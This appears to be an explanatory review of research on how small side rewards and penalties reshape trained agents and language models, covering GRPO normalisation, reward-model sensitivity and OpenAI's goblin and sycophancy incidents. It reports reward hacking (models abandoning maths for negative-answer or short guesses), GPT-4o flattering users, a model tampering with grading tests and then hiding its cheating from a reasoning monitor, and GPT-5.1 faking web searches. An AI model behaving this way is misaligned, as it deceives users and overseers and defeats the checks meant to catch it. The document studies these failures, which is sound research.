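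The average episode took 29 steps with the penalty and 75 without. Wu and colleagues do not say whether these averages include failed attempts. If they do, and each failure lasts 640 steps, successful attempts took about 16 steps in both groups, and the failures account for the whole difference.

It is also unclear which part of the penalty helped, the information about distance or the constant deduction per step. Wu and colleagues have planned a larger experiment with ten new training runs for each of six reward functions, including a constant deduction per step, a plain distance penalty and a potential-based version. They had no results as of September 2026. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* reports that converting an exploration bonus into potential-based form made agents in the same environment learn faster and end with a better policy.

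Wu and colleagues also searched for a good penalty weight by repeatedly training new agents and favouring weights that had led to success. The average weight they tried fell from 0.106 in the first round to 0.017 in the fourth. This fits the theoretical case for small penalties, but they did not compare the chosen weights in a separate test.

### Slightly different rewards for a language model

Xu tested whether a small reward change can alter a large model's behaviour. Xu trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles text and images, on prompts about safety, human values and general topics, with a separate reward model for each kind of prompt. Two training runs used the same data and differed only in the safety reward model, which was slightly modified in one of them. The two resulting models performed very differently on several tests of safety and human values that were unlike the training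 data.

A third run used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Its results also differed greatly from those of the first run.

Xu takes this as evidence that the optimal policy is unstable, but the experiment cannot show that. Xu does not state how much the modification changed the rewards, so the change cannot be compared with a bound. The experiment also used only one model per condition, and language models trained with identical rewards can differ noticeably between runs. Xu acknowledges that the theory concerns the exact optimum, while random variation in training also constantly disturbs the policy.

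Xu also discusses a length penalty that worked as intended. The method gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token (a word or piece of a word) by which the answer misses a requested length. The trained models kept to the requested lengths and solved more problems than a model with a hard limit on length. The small penalties add up. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and missing it by about 3,333 cancels the reward for a correct answer.

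### How normalisation undoes a small weight

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied training a language model with one reward for correct answers and a side reward for something easier. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on hard maths problems. In one experiment, the side reward was for answers shorter than 200 tokens. In another, it was for negative final answers. This reward was deliberately flawed, since only about 5% of the problems have negative solutions. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

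| Model | Side reward for | Correctness only | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Short answers | 48.1 | 13.8 | 20.2 |
| 1.7 billion | Negative answers | 48.1 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | Short answers | 63.4 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| 4 billion | Negative answers | 63.4 | 4.1 | 61.6 |

With equal weights, the models gave negative answers almost every time, or replaced their solutions with a guess of about nine tokens. Reducing the side reward's weight to 0.1 prevented this in only one of the four cases.

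The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is part of the explanation. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes an answer more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

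Suppose a group has eight answers, a correct answer earns 0.9 and a short one earns 0.1. The scores are:

| Answers in the group | Score of the correct answer | Score of the short, wrong answer | Score of each long, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct and long, seven long and wrong | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| One correct and long, one short and wrong, six long and wrong | +2.63 | −0.08 | −0.42 |
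| One short and wrong, seven long and wrong | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |

If the group contains a correct answer, the small weight works as intended, and the short guess gets a slightly negative score. If the group contains no correct answer, the guess scores 2.65, the same as a correct answer would in a group of wrong ones. This happens because the guess's reward of 0.1 is the only difference within the group, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that difference up. The score would be the same if the weight were 0.001.

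Groups with no correct answer are common on hard problems. Before training, the smaller model solved only 14% of the test problems in four attempts.

Li and colleagues calculated the side reward's effect in a simplified model with a single prompt. A shortcut always earns the side reward, an honest attempt is correct with probability ρ, and no answer earns both rewards. The honest attempt has the higher expected reward if the ratio of the side reward's weight to the correctness reward's weight is below ρ. The last two columns give the largest ratio at which GRPO with groups of eight still converges to honest attempts.

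| Chance ρ that an honest attempt is correct | Ratio below which honest attempts earn more | GRPO, starting with 85% honest attempts | GRPO, starting with 10% honest attempts and 60% shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

GRPO tolerates larger side rewards on easy prompts than the expected rewards would suggest, but much smaller ones on hard prompts. When ρ was 0.2 or less, the shortcut took over at every ratio tested, down to 0.001, even when 85% of attempts were honest at the start. A training set usually contains both easy and hard prompts, so no single positive weight is safe for all of them.

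The same mechanism can explain why a smaller weight mostly delays the model's shift to the shortcut. As the model uses the shortcut more often, it gives fewer correct answers, so more groups contain none and the side reward counts in full more often. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for negative answers with the smaller model. Lower weights postponed the decline, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and 2% to 3% accuracy.

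The problem is easy to miss because it appears late in training. For most of the run, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with equal weights was about as accurate as one trained on correctness alone. Its accuracy then fell to 4%, compared with 71% for the other model.

The simplified model does not explain every result. The 4-billion model started with fewer correct answers than the smaller one (4.9% against 6.8%), but it resisted the side reward for negative answers at a weight of 0.1 and the smaller one did not. The outcome may depend on how quickly a model learns to solve the problems, as well as on how many it can solve at first.

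### Failures of the objective and failures of learning

The results of Li and colleagues make it possible to tell the two kinds of failure apart. One can score the finished models on the same weighted reward that the failed run was meant to maximise. For the smaller model and the side reward for negative answers, this gives:

| Weight of the side reward | Weighted reward of the model that always answers negatively | Weighted reward of the model trained on correctness alone |
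|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

At weights of 0.1 and 0.2, the model that always answers negatively earns less than another model that the same amount of training can produce, so learning failed. Above about 0.23 it earns more, so the failure at weights of 0.3 and above was caused by the objective. With the side reward for short answers at a weight of 0.1, both models also ended with a lower weighted reward than correctness-only training would have given them.

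The clearest failure of learning came from a method that adjusts the side reward's weight during training. Once more than half of the answers earned the side reward, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The smaller model still ended with 99.9% negative answers and an accuracy of 2.5%. The final reward was the task reward, so the side reward could not have changed which policy was optimal. The model probably failed to recover because it had almost stopped giving correct answers. When all answers in a group earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

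One possible remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. In the simplified model, training then settles on whichever choice has the higher expected reward. That would prevent this failure of learning, but it can't fix an objective that rewards the wrong choice more. When Li and colleagues left out the division and used equal weights, both models still gave negative answers every time. Even weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the shortcut a higher expected reward on any problem that the model solves less than 11% of the time.

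Penalising departures from the starting model did not work well either. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the models still abandoned the task, and with a weight of 1, they hardly improved. The formula for the best policy suggests why. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty of weight 1 lets the odds of one answer against another change by at most a factor of e (about 2.7), too little to make a rare correct answer the usual one. A penalty of weight 0.01 allows a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which is no restriction in practice. These factors are only a guide, because GRPO rescales the rewards and applies the penalty token by token.

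Li and colleagues had more success giving the side reward only for correct answers. A wrong answer then gets no reward, however short it is. The larger model solved 58.1% of problems in four attempts, compared with 63.4% for correctness-only training, and its answers were 44% shorter. With the side reward for negative answers, it solved 63.2%.

### Side rewards in released models

OpenAI has described several cases in which an extra reward changed its models' behavior. The descriptions don't include enough detail to compute a flip threshold, but some of the causes are fairly clear.

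OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures. It traces the habit to a reward used to train a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward favoured creature metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so on average its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses did.

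The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where this reward did not apply, and mentions there rose by nearly the same proportion during training. The bounds treat each prompt as a separate state, so a reward in one state gives the agent no reason to change its choice in an unrelated one. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns from one can change its answers to others. If nothing in the reward counts against mentioning goblins elsewhere, the habit may not even be suboptimal. OpenAI adds that developers sometimes reuse a model's answers as training examples, which reinforces such a habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

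A more serious case came earlier, in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so flattery may have earned more reward under the new mixture, which would make this a failure of the objective. But OpenAI could not isolate the effect of the new reward because it had made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

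A penalty can also change how a model misbehaves without stopping the misbehavior. Xu discusses an experiment in which a model learned to tamper with the tests that graded its code. The researchers added a penalty whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in the model's written reasoning. The model then passed the tests honestly more often, but when it did cheat, the monitor almost never detected it. The objective was at fault, because cheating without writing about it avoided the penalty and still earned the reward for passing.

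GPT-5.1 developed another deceptive habit, which OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking lists as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". According to a passage attributed to OpenAI and quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a training bug rewarded superficial use of web tools, so the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. According to the same passage, this made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour at release.
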